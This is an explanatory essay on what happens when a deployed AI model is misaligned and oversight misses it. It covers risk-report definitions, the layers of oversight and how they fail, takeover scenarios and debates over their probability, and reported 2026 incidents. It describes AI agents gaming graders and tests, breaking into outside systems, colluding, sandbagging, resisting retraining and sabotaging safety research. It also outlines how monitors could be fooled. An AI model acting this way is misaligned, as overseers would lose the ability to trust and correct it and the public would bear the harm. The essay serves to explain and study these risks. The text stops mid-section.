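# What happens when a deployed AI model is misaligned and oversight misses it

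## What misalignment, oversight and deployment mean here

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The large language models behind chatbots and coding tools first learn to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Later stages of training reward some kinds of output and discourage others. The trained model usually does roughly what its developers wanted. Sometimes it also does something they did not want, and researchers call this misalignment when it is more than a simple mistake. Misalignment has become more pressing because companies now run these models as agents that execute commands, edit files, search the web and send messages for hours or days, while a person checks on them occasionally or not at all. A misaligned agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does damage when a person acts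 on its bad advice.

Serious harm of this sort comes at the end of a series of events. Training gives a model an aim nobody intended, the model passes its developers' checks, and someone deploys it. At some point the unintended aim and the assigned job require different actions, and the model acts on the aim. People may or may not notice, and they then prevent the harm, limit it or suffer it. The series can stop at any step, and much of the disagreement about the danger is about which steps would actually happen.

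A model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the phrase to explain why developers can be surprised by their own models. Developers shape the conditions of training but do not program the outcome, and each further layer of training and filtering makes it harder to say why the model does what it does.

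### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it "unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the model's constitution" (the constitution is Anthropic's written statement of how its Claude models should behave). Second, the computation influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

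The definition applies to computations, so the same model can be misaligned in one task and aligned in the next. A model that schemes internally and then gives a harmless answer also counts as misaligned, provided the scheming contributed to the answer. The definition doesn't specify how to detect this, and the reasonable person in Anthropic's definition may need tools for reading a model's internal activity that do not exist yet.

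Misalignment does not include honest mistakes. An agent that deletes a database because it misread a file name has made a mistake, but it is misaligned if it deletes the database because that is the quickest way to clear an error message, despite seeing evidence that people need the data.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the definition with approval but asks for two changes. The first is to replace "constitution" with whatever specification a developer has, so that the definition works outside Anthropic. The second is to require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified on reflection, since in some situations every option breaks a rule. The post also includes an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an agent can create a misaligned system through carelessness alone, for instance when it starts up many subordinate agents. With the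 first change, misalignment means that a model's computation serves something its developers, or a reasonable and informed person, would object to.

Anthropic then divides misalignment along several lines, of which three matter most for what follows.

Misalignment is coherent when a model's bad behaviour consistently serves one objective, and incoherent when the behaviour is scattered and serves no common objective. A bookkeeper who moves a little money into the same private account every month is coherently misaligned, while one who pads an expense claim in March, throws away an awkward receipt in June and is otherwise dependable is incoherently misaligned. The standard for coherence has to be loose, as thezvi points out, because people are not fully coherent either. The distinction matters because small acts that serve one objective can add up.

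Pervasive misalignment shows across many kinds of input, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that tests may plausibly miss them, just as a driver who speeds only on empty roads at night will pass a driving test. Qureshi, in notes to a podcast interview, describes a model whose trigger was a mention of the sea, which no evaluator would think to try. The writer thezvi doubts that calling misalignment context-dependent offers much comfort, because the trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal. This concern about danger seems right, but the distinction is still useful to testers because it affects how long they would have to search.

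Misalignment is known if developers have reason to think it exists in a given form and severity, and unknown otherwise. A shop owner who knows that the night clerk gives friends free coffee can live with it or change the rota, but can't respond to the clerk copying the keys without knowing about it. Developers may also know the form of a problem but not its severity. Anthropic had described mild recklessness in its models before 2026, but did not expect the severity it found that year, when some of them broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

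A hidden goal here is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour without its overseers knowing about it. CSIS considers it unproven that models can develop the most worrying kind, a stable objective that makes undermining human control a lasting goal rather than a tactic for one situation.

### The layers of oversight, and four ways they fail

Oversight covers everything people use to notice and stop bad behaviour by a model. It begins in training. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic lists checks on training tasks, monitoring of the training data, and attempts by its own staff to defeat that monitoring. Before release, auditors put the model into contrived situations and examine what it does, sometimes with tools that partly show its internal activity. Because staff may use a model long before customers do, Anthropic also reviews it before internal use.

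Once the model is working, monitors check what it does. Most are AI models that read the logs afterwards, including the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). A few run live and can block an action. Developers also use ordinary engineering barriers: sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), a second reader for every code change, and protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone would need to run a copy).

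People outside the company also provide some oversight, though little so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the August assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal text and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

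Anthropic counts the model's own good conduct as a layer too: "Ultimately, Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." If the model is misaligned, that layer has already failed, so safety depends on the others.

Oversight can fail because nobody checks whether it is working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the report it discusses, mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automatic filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. That filter guarded against people seeking chemical or biological weapons, not against a misaligned model, but the failure is of the same kind because staff believed a safeguard was working and nothing prompted anyone to check.

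Oversight can also fail when someone checks the model but the check misses the problem. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the conduct behind the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic attributes this to never having run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A check can also miss a problem because the model recognises it as a check, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a November model, a judge tied the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Opus 5, from earlier in the year, the share was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate in which direction, or how far, this recognition changed the models' behaviour. A model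 might behave better under test, or it might deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. The broader term is covert capability, a model's ability to deliberately undermine its oversight without anyone noticing.

A third possibility is that oversight detects the behavior but people misjudge it. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the break-ins, in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had distorted the evidence to suit the task, and that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". An automated monitor that was later shown the worst of the transcripts made much the same error, accepting the model's argument that nothing in the transcript was real.

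Finally, people can find and understand the problem but be unable to stop it. For example, if an agent has copied its weights to a rented computer abroad, its developers may know exactly what happened but have no way to shut down the copy. When people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whether for a week or permanently, the situation is usually called "loss of control."

These failures need different remedies. A more accurate detector doesn't help when nobody reads the logs. If a copy of the model is already beyond the overseers' control, assigning more people to read logs doesn't help either.

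### Inside the company and outside it

Deployment is the use of a model for real work. It is external when customers use the model and internal when the company that built it does. The public mostly hears about external deployment, when a model launches. Internal deployment starts earlier, and a launch does not always follow. For example, the August assessment covered Model 2, Anthropic's most capable system at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it, but SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering.

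Customers use a model in more varied ways than the company's own staff do, so they are more likely to hit a rare trigger for misaligned behaviour. Staff may give an agent access to the code, data and computers used to build the next model, and outsiders can see little of this internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from such use, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

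An agent in that position can affect later models because it helps build them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. A misaligned agent could put a backdoor in that code for a later model to use, or tamper with that model's training data. It could also falsify safety research, or do it lazily, so that developers trust a method that does not work. These are all sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that damage the work, systems or decisions of the organisation using the model. Writing about earlier experiments, Anthropic compared such a model to a trusted employee who begins to work against the company. It added that the models in those experiments generally preferred ethical means, and turned to harmful ones when the researchers had blocked the ethical ones.

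A model can influence its successor unintentionally. Qureshi recounts an experiment in which researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers that looked meaningless. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out anything associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models were built from the same base model, as is usual within one company.

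Misalignment may also spread among copies of a model running at the same time. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that this risk will grow as companies give agents lasting memory and let them read more of one another's context. It finds only one company risk report, from Anthropic, that explicitly discusses the possibility.

### A coding agent that helps to build its successor

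In an invented example, a company has a coding agent that only its own staff use. Among other jobs, the agent maintains the program that grades the next model's work during training. Some of the transcripts the program grades are very long, and the new model may have made a mistake in them and covered it up. These transcripts take so long to process that a nightly test of the program keeps exceeding its time limit. The agent edits the program to skip any transcript above a certain length and give it full marks. The test now passes, but the new model can cover up its mistakes in long jobs without losing marks.

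Whether the agent was misaligned depends on the computation behind the edit. If it mistook the long transcripts for duplicates, it made an honest mistake. If it registered that they mattered but skipped them because the test would still pass, it was misaligned in a minor way. If it aimed to leave its successor free to deceive people, the edit was sabotage in the service of a hidden goal. The edited lines of code are identical in all three cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes something like the third case in simulations, where agents covertly altered code and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later.

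The story can end without harm if an engineer replaces the whole grading program for unrelated reasons a week later, before any training begins. The edit then never affects a model, and the company never learns that it had a problem.

The harm can be caught early. A colleague reading the edit before it goes live asks why long transcripts should pass automatically, and rejects the edit. This takes an afternoon, plus a few days if the company sensibly reviews the agent's other edits.

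In a worse version, the reviewer approves the edit. Three months after launch, customers find that the new model hides errors in long jobs, and engineers trace the behavior to the skipped transcripts. The engineers can repair the grader and retrain the model, but they can't undo the decisions customers have already made based on its work.

The harm may also never be traced to its cause. Engineers could notice the concealment, attribute it to bad data, and train away the most obvious cases. The grading program would still skip long transcripts when it grades the next model.

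Two terms from risk assessment apply to these endings. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and the unmitigated share is the part of a potential harm that remains after detection and response. The agent makes the same edit in every ending, and the last three differ mainly in the unmitigated share.

### Reward hacking, or damage without a plan

Reward hacking is a form of misalignment in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way instead of doing the task. It arises from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score for each result and gradually shifts towards whatever scored higher. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Problems arise when the score doesn't match what the owner wants.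 If the owner wants a clean house but the score measures visible clutter, the robot may learn to push things under the table, because nothing in its training rewarded it for actually cleaning.

Developers cannot simply switch this tendency off. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search for whatever scores well also produced AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that broke with centuries of human practice. Their collection of 26 cases, from the work of more than a hundred researchers, includes recent ones in which the abilities of large language models made the problem worse.

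The coding agent fits the pattern. Its developers trained it on programming tasks and rewarded it when tests passed, so it learned to make tests pass. It isn't trying to influence its successor, and it doesn't plan beyond tonight's test. The damage is large only because the agent's work feeds directly into another model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar account of that summer's incidents, attributing them to a security failure, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's later, fuller assessment found no sign of goals beyond each model's assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence.

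A milder form of misalignment can arise without training. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* describes "in-context reward hacking", in which feedback during use causes the misalignment. For example, an agent that posts messages, sees how many people respond and rewrites them to draw more responses could drift towards nastier messages without any change to its weights.

An agent that cheats only to pass a test should be easier to deal with than one with a hidden goal, because it has no reason to resist correction and stops once the test passes. But this cheating may lead to more serious misalignment. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became misaligned in broader ways, including sabotage, that nobody had trained into it.

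## The view that hidden goals could end human control for good

Some researchers expect a much worse ending than any in the coding agent's story. They think a capable enough AI system with a hidden goal could permanently take control from people, and might kill everyone. They disagree widely about how likely this is, but most argue that many different goals would give a system reason to gather resources and avoid correction. On this argument, a system that understands its situation will behave well while people can still stop it, and will act against them once it expects to succeed.

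### How a harmless goal could lead to a takeover

Suppose the coding agent cared about passing all future tests, not only tonight's. That goal isn't hostile to people, but engineers who retrained the agent might remove it, so the agent would have a reason to prevent retraining. More computers would let it pass more tests, and control over the people who write the tests would help even more. The agent would have similar reasons if it cared about proving theorems or making one customer rich. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining power.

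This is why people who hold this view think an AI disaster would differ from an industrial accident. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares the two. Radioactive waste is hard to remove, but a misaligned system with a long-term goal might also plan to prevent its removal, and might be better at planning than the people trying to remove it.

Open disobedience would lead to retraining, so an agent like this would cooperate at first. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this could mislead careful developers. In its scenario, driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders as they get smarter over the years, so people reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox. It cooperates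 more and more as it gets smarter, so they let it out, and it attacks. Bostrom calls this switch the "treacherous turn".

Bostrom also describes less obvious versions. A system that does not care about its own survival might malfunction on purpose in a way that falsely reassures its engineers, so that they trust a successor with the same goal. Another system, with the goal of making its sponsor happy, might pursue that goal honestly for years, until it becomes able to create that happiness by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A test for deception in those early years would find none.

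It is only partly fair to complain that the treacherous turn makes good behaviour worthless as evidence, so that nothing could count against the theory. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to try for power clumsily and get caught, in what he calls warning shots, and a long absence of such attempts would be mildly reassuring. But he also points out that a system needs similar levels of understanding to see why power is useful and to avoid getting caught. The period of clumsy attempts could therefore be short or never happen.

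Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most confident version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training selects for behaviour and gives developers little control over the goals that produce it. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving offspring but produced people who love sweet food and invented sweeteners without calories. They expect the aims of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, to be just as remote from its training. They think people would die, even if it didn't hate them, because it used the resources they live on or because they might build a rival to it. They also think developers get only one real attempt, because the first true test of a method that worked on weaker systems comes when its failure would be fatal.

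### Losing control slowly, or all at once

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training models on human feedback, has long doubted that the disaster would come from one malicious machine surprising its makers. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two other ways it could happen.

The slow scenario begins with the fact that machine learning is better at improving what people can measure quickly than at achieving what they actually want. An automated police force, for example, can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime, discouraging complaints or hiding its own failures. At first people notice and choose a better measure. As the systems grow more complicated, people leave that choice to AI too, which pursues some easy measure of its own. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed people disagree in good faith about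 whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Human judgement matters less every year, but at no point does everyone agree that people have lost control.

In the other story, training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They score well because doing good work is an excellent way to gain influence. They will also seem nice if developers favour that. They make themselves useful for years, and people fix the occasional small failure, such as an automated company stealing its customers' money. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would have forced them to act.

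Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack occurs. Some automated systems fail, which worsens the crisis and pushes other systems into conditions they didn't encounter in training. Systems that cooperated because it was to their advantage now gain more by seizing what they can. They can all defect without coordinating because the same change in circumstances gives each of them the same reason. When the crisis ends, the influence-seeking systems remain, and people can no longer remove them. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which generals give an order one day and find that it isn't carried out.

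*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI has hidden goals. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who refuse are at a competitive disadvantage. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another, as when a company that no longer needs workers lobbies a government that no longer needs their taxes. The result could be as permanent as a takeover, and a perfect detector of hidden goals would not prevent it. However, a process this slow gives people years to object while they still have votes and courts.

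### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated how likely a takeover is by dividing the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Soares gave his own quick figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, also went through the premises.

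| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
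| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. To make it false, an AI only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many of the remaining problems. But he expected some companies to deploy systems they had doubts about, for profit or for fear of falling behind.

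The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave the premise a 35% chance of being false, mainly because he expected warning shots to come first and because everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. He thought damage on this scale had a less than even chance of leading to a complete loss of human power, since the situation would be dire but the world might still recover.

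Carlsmith told readers to treat his 5% estimate as very tentative. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave results of about 0.1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

Soares thinks the method itself produces low numbers. If a cautious person gives each step roughly even odds, six steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three steps to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares notes that 5% falls between the two. He suggests being much more confident about the later steps, because if the early ones have already come true, something is probably driving all of them. He also shows how the same method can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75%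 and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Using a three-step version of the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe at 77%, which he thought was probably too low.

In a reply printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that some claims really do need many things to go wrong. For example, the chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery, should be tiny. He also doubts that survival needs all three of the conditions Soares lists, since a mediocre research community might well solve an easy problem. Both points are fair. A shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument also gives 5%, but this is a weak check because he adjusted his numbers to be consistent.

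The superforecasters' figures suggest that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises does affect the estimate. When asked for the overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians, since the result need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. The superforecasters were about twice as confident as Carlsmith that the first three premises would all come true (42% against his 21%). But they were more optimistic than he was about what happens once misaligned systems are in use, because they expected people to contain the damage.

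The first two premises are much easier to accept now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long projects and the incentive to build better ones is obvious. If both premises are certain, the product of Carlsmith's other four probabilities is about 10%. Also doubling his 40% for the fifth premise would give about 20%.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Carlsmith's premises are far less likely than Carlsmith does. As an early reviewer of the argument, he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and put the overall probability at 0.00002%. His main reason, set out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that nobody has shown that AI systems would pursue power strongly enough to support the argument.

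### Where holders of the view stand in late 2026

In November 2026, Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will intervene, which would lower the risk.

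In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published a week later, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. The two estimates are consistent, since a steady risk of about 20% a year adds up to roughly even odds over three years. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself. Much of his concern is about speed, and he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Although they are strong evidence of ability, those results aren't evidence of hostile goals.

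Others who build or study these systems give similar figures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sharply shortens the group's earlier forecasts. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts are about ability, not takeover, so they bear on Carlsmith's first premise and on how many years remain to make his third one false.

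Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they are personal judgements about different events: takeover within three years, extinction within ten and catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith warned that he and most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were already worried. The same is probably true of most people quoted here.

Ajeya Cotra bases her concern on an incident in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents secretly worked together to cheat on a test and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their readiness to help one another, their work on projects that outlasted any single agent, and their attempts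 to disguise what they had done.

Cotra thinks one more jump of this size could produce agents that try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expected agents to be able to do this within about six months, by early 2027. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit more capable models as the company built them. The company would hand more and more of its work to systems it no longer controlled. Once governments and armed forces also depended on those systems, the agents could seize power by force. The six-month estimate applies only to the hidden operation, though some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time.

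Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, with no agreed scale behind it. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from human investigators. Everything after the hidden operation is still a prediction. Even so, the incident is better evidence than the thought experiments this view used to rest on, because it shows many agents working together toward something their developers did not want.

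### Whether training produces goals of this kind

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers tend to treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals, the second is that many agents would therefore pursue power, and the third is that many would do so even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument that AI could take over needs the third claim, while most of the evidence people offer supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

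An AI might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. To pose the threat Carlsmith describes, it would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or value something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. Ordinary misalignment can be milder. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overrates situations in which people drink green tea, which is misaligned but no danger to anyone.

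He is also unconvinced by the standard examples of training gone wrong. In one, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone on Earth a tumour in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

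That refusal is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer and still not act on it. The Anthropic models that broke into outside companies in 2026 could surely have explained why doing so is wrong. But Thorstad's broader distinction still holds. Those models' willingness to do harm for an assigned exercise was a step towards caring too little about people, but a takeover would need lasting goals, and nothing suggested that the models had any goals after the exercise ended.

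Christiano himself was unsure about this step in 2019. *What failure looks like* argues that a blind search would be more likely to find a goal that leads to influence-seeking than one developers intend, because there are far more goals of the first kind. Training, however, changes a model little by little, and the model may settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

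The Hugging Face attack slightly supports the pessimists' view. Some agents accepted failure at their own task so that the group could learn something useful, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. The models may have picked up team loyalty from human writing, or training may have rewarded something broader than anyone realised. Either way, the agents acted on an unintended aim that went beyond a single task. But that aim lasted only days and concerned a test. Experimenters can also give a model a hidden goal on purpose, but that doesn't show how often ordinary training would create one.

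### Whether access to computers becomes lasting power

An AI that seeks power still has to get it and keep it. Carlsmith lists what it would need, including money, computers, automated factories, people willing to work for it, and secrecy. Each of these has limits. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. New technology takes laboratories, staff and failed experiments. The people defending themselves would have AI too, and other misaligned systems might get in the way. A system can outperform any human at many tasks and still be unable to beat large organisations with good tools.

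Soares believes that enough intelligence removes most of these obstacles. He imagines a system that understands proteins so well that it can design microscopic machines and pay strangers over the internet to make the parts. The machines would spread into every human body, then all kill at the same moment. Carlsmith answered that such stories depend heavily on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, and that a quick takeover is much harder to describe without them. This disagreement explains much of the gap between 5% and 77%. So far it rests on intuitions about what a superintelligence could invent, and experience with current models can't settle it.

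In Cotra's route, people hand over the power themselves, which avoids the problem. The company pays for the computers, and governments choose to depend on the systems. This is more believable than a route that relies on microscopic machines, but it takes longer, and the hidden operation would have to survive every audit, hardware change and security fix. It would also need to recruit newer models, which might have different goals or report it. In July, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated readily, so recruitment is at least easier to imagine than it was a year ago.

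An AI could also weaken resistance by turning people against one another. In Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Christiano describes a government trying to shut down a dangerous system while the system spreads confusion. An ordinary person couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology company misusing AI. This tactic needs no new science, and politicians have long used it.

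Whether any of this succeeds depends partly on how people respond to the early failures. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and he thinks frightening AI incidents could similarly lead to recalls, laws and treaties. Soares expects people to waste every warning. His example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments have not managed to ban this research, though he considers its benefits dubious and only a handful of academics defend it, whereas enormous businesses back AI.

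Carlsmith asked Soares to imagine a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Carlsmith predicted that the disaster would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to cause this reaction, but he doubts that one will happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill 50 million people and still weak enough for the survivors to defeat.

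The incidents of 2026 were far smaller and have alarmed specialists more than they have changed what companies do. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because a less cautious rival could otherwise steal the methods of a company that slowed down for safety. Constantin reports that Christiano estimates fixing the security would take at least some months and possibly a year. Christiano concedes that few people share his view.

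## The view that sabotage inside organisations is the near danger, and so far unlikely

Anthropic's risk assessments focus on a danger that could arise well before any takeover. A misaligned model could abuse the access that AI companies already give their models. This might harm nobody until the company relied on work the model had damaged to build a far more capable model, which could eventually lead to a permanent loss of human control. On this view, present models can't cause that loss directly and probably won't make it more likely.

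This view is attractive mainly because people can check much of it. A company can test whether a particular model is able to tamper with an experiment unnoticed, while people have to rely on intuition to judge whether a superintelligence could design deadly microscopic machines.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, makes this case for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe, so merely ruining a customer's accounts would not count. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely when models are unreliable at complex work and people review everything they do. It considers sabotage "highly plausible" when models do major technical jobs with as little supervision as senior staff get, depending on the models' goals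 and how closely anyone monitors them.

Anthropic's wider risk report of the same month describes the harm from sabotage as a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2%, a 50% rise would bring it to 3%. The expected harm from sabotage would then be half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself, which is why Anthropic ranks sabotage among its four priority dangers.

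Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe much the same danger in terms of a model's capabilities. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the higher one when this remains true even if automated monitors read its written reasoning. DeepMind has argued that its models cannot yet scheme in this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists undermining safeguards among the risks that need more research, and sets no formal threshold for it. Its examples include deception, colluding with a model that is supposed to oversee the first one, and planting weaknesses in safety code.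 Anthropic's reports examine a particular model's circumstances in more detail, including its access, its apparent inclinations and who monitors it.

Anthropic describes eight pathways to serious sabotage. None is a catastrophe in itself, but Anthropic expects almost all the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come through one of them or something similar. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that each pathway adds little risk for Opus 4.6, but has reservations about three.

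### Poor work and tampering in safety research

A model could hold back safety research by doing it badly. Anthropic's examples include buggy code, invented data, slow experiments, unpromising ideas and wrong answers to small questions such as what is causing a bug. Each act is easy and looks like ordinary incompetence. Together they could leave the company without the safeguards it needs when its next model is ready. Anyone harmed by that model would suffer far more harm than the company, which would lose time and money.

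To have this effect, the model would need to do poor work very often, but not so much worse on safety than on other subjects that researchers noticed. The comparison might be hard to make, because research areas differ in difficulty. Monitors might also miss the poor work, since a model may not need to reason in writing before taking an easy chance to do it. In one exercise, Anthropic instructed models to behave oddly and had an automated auditor examine them. The auditor identified the problem in seven of ten cases, and one of the three it missed involved a model that passively held back on research.

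Anthropic therefore relies mainly on its finding that Opus 4.6 has no apparent tendency to do this. It adds that people take part in every critical stage of its research, so deliberately poor work would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment or safeguard takes. A fourfold delay would still be a large loss, because a safeguard that should take three months would take a year, and AI companies now release several generations of models in a year.

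Targeted tampering requires far fewer acts. For example, a model could alter an experiment so that a useless monitoring method seems to catch every attack, and the company might then rely on that method to monitor its next model. Again, people outside the company would suffer the greatest harm. Anyone who saw the alteration would recognise it as misconduct, so the model would have to act when it was unlikely to be seen, and perhaps reassure colleagues who found the result odd.

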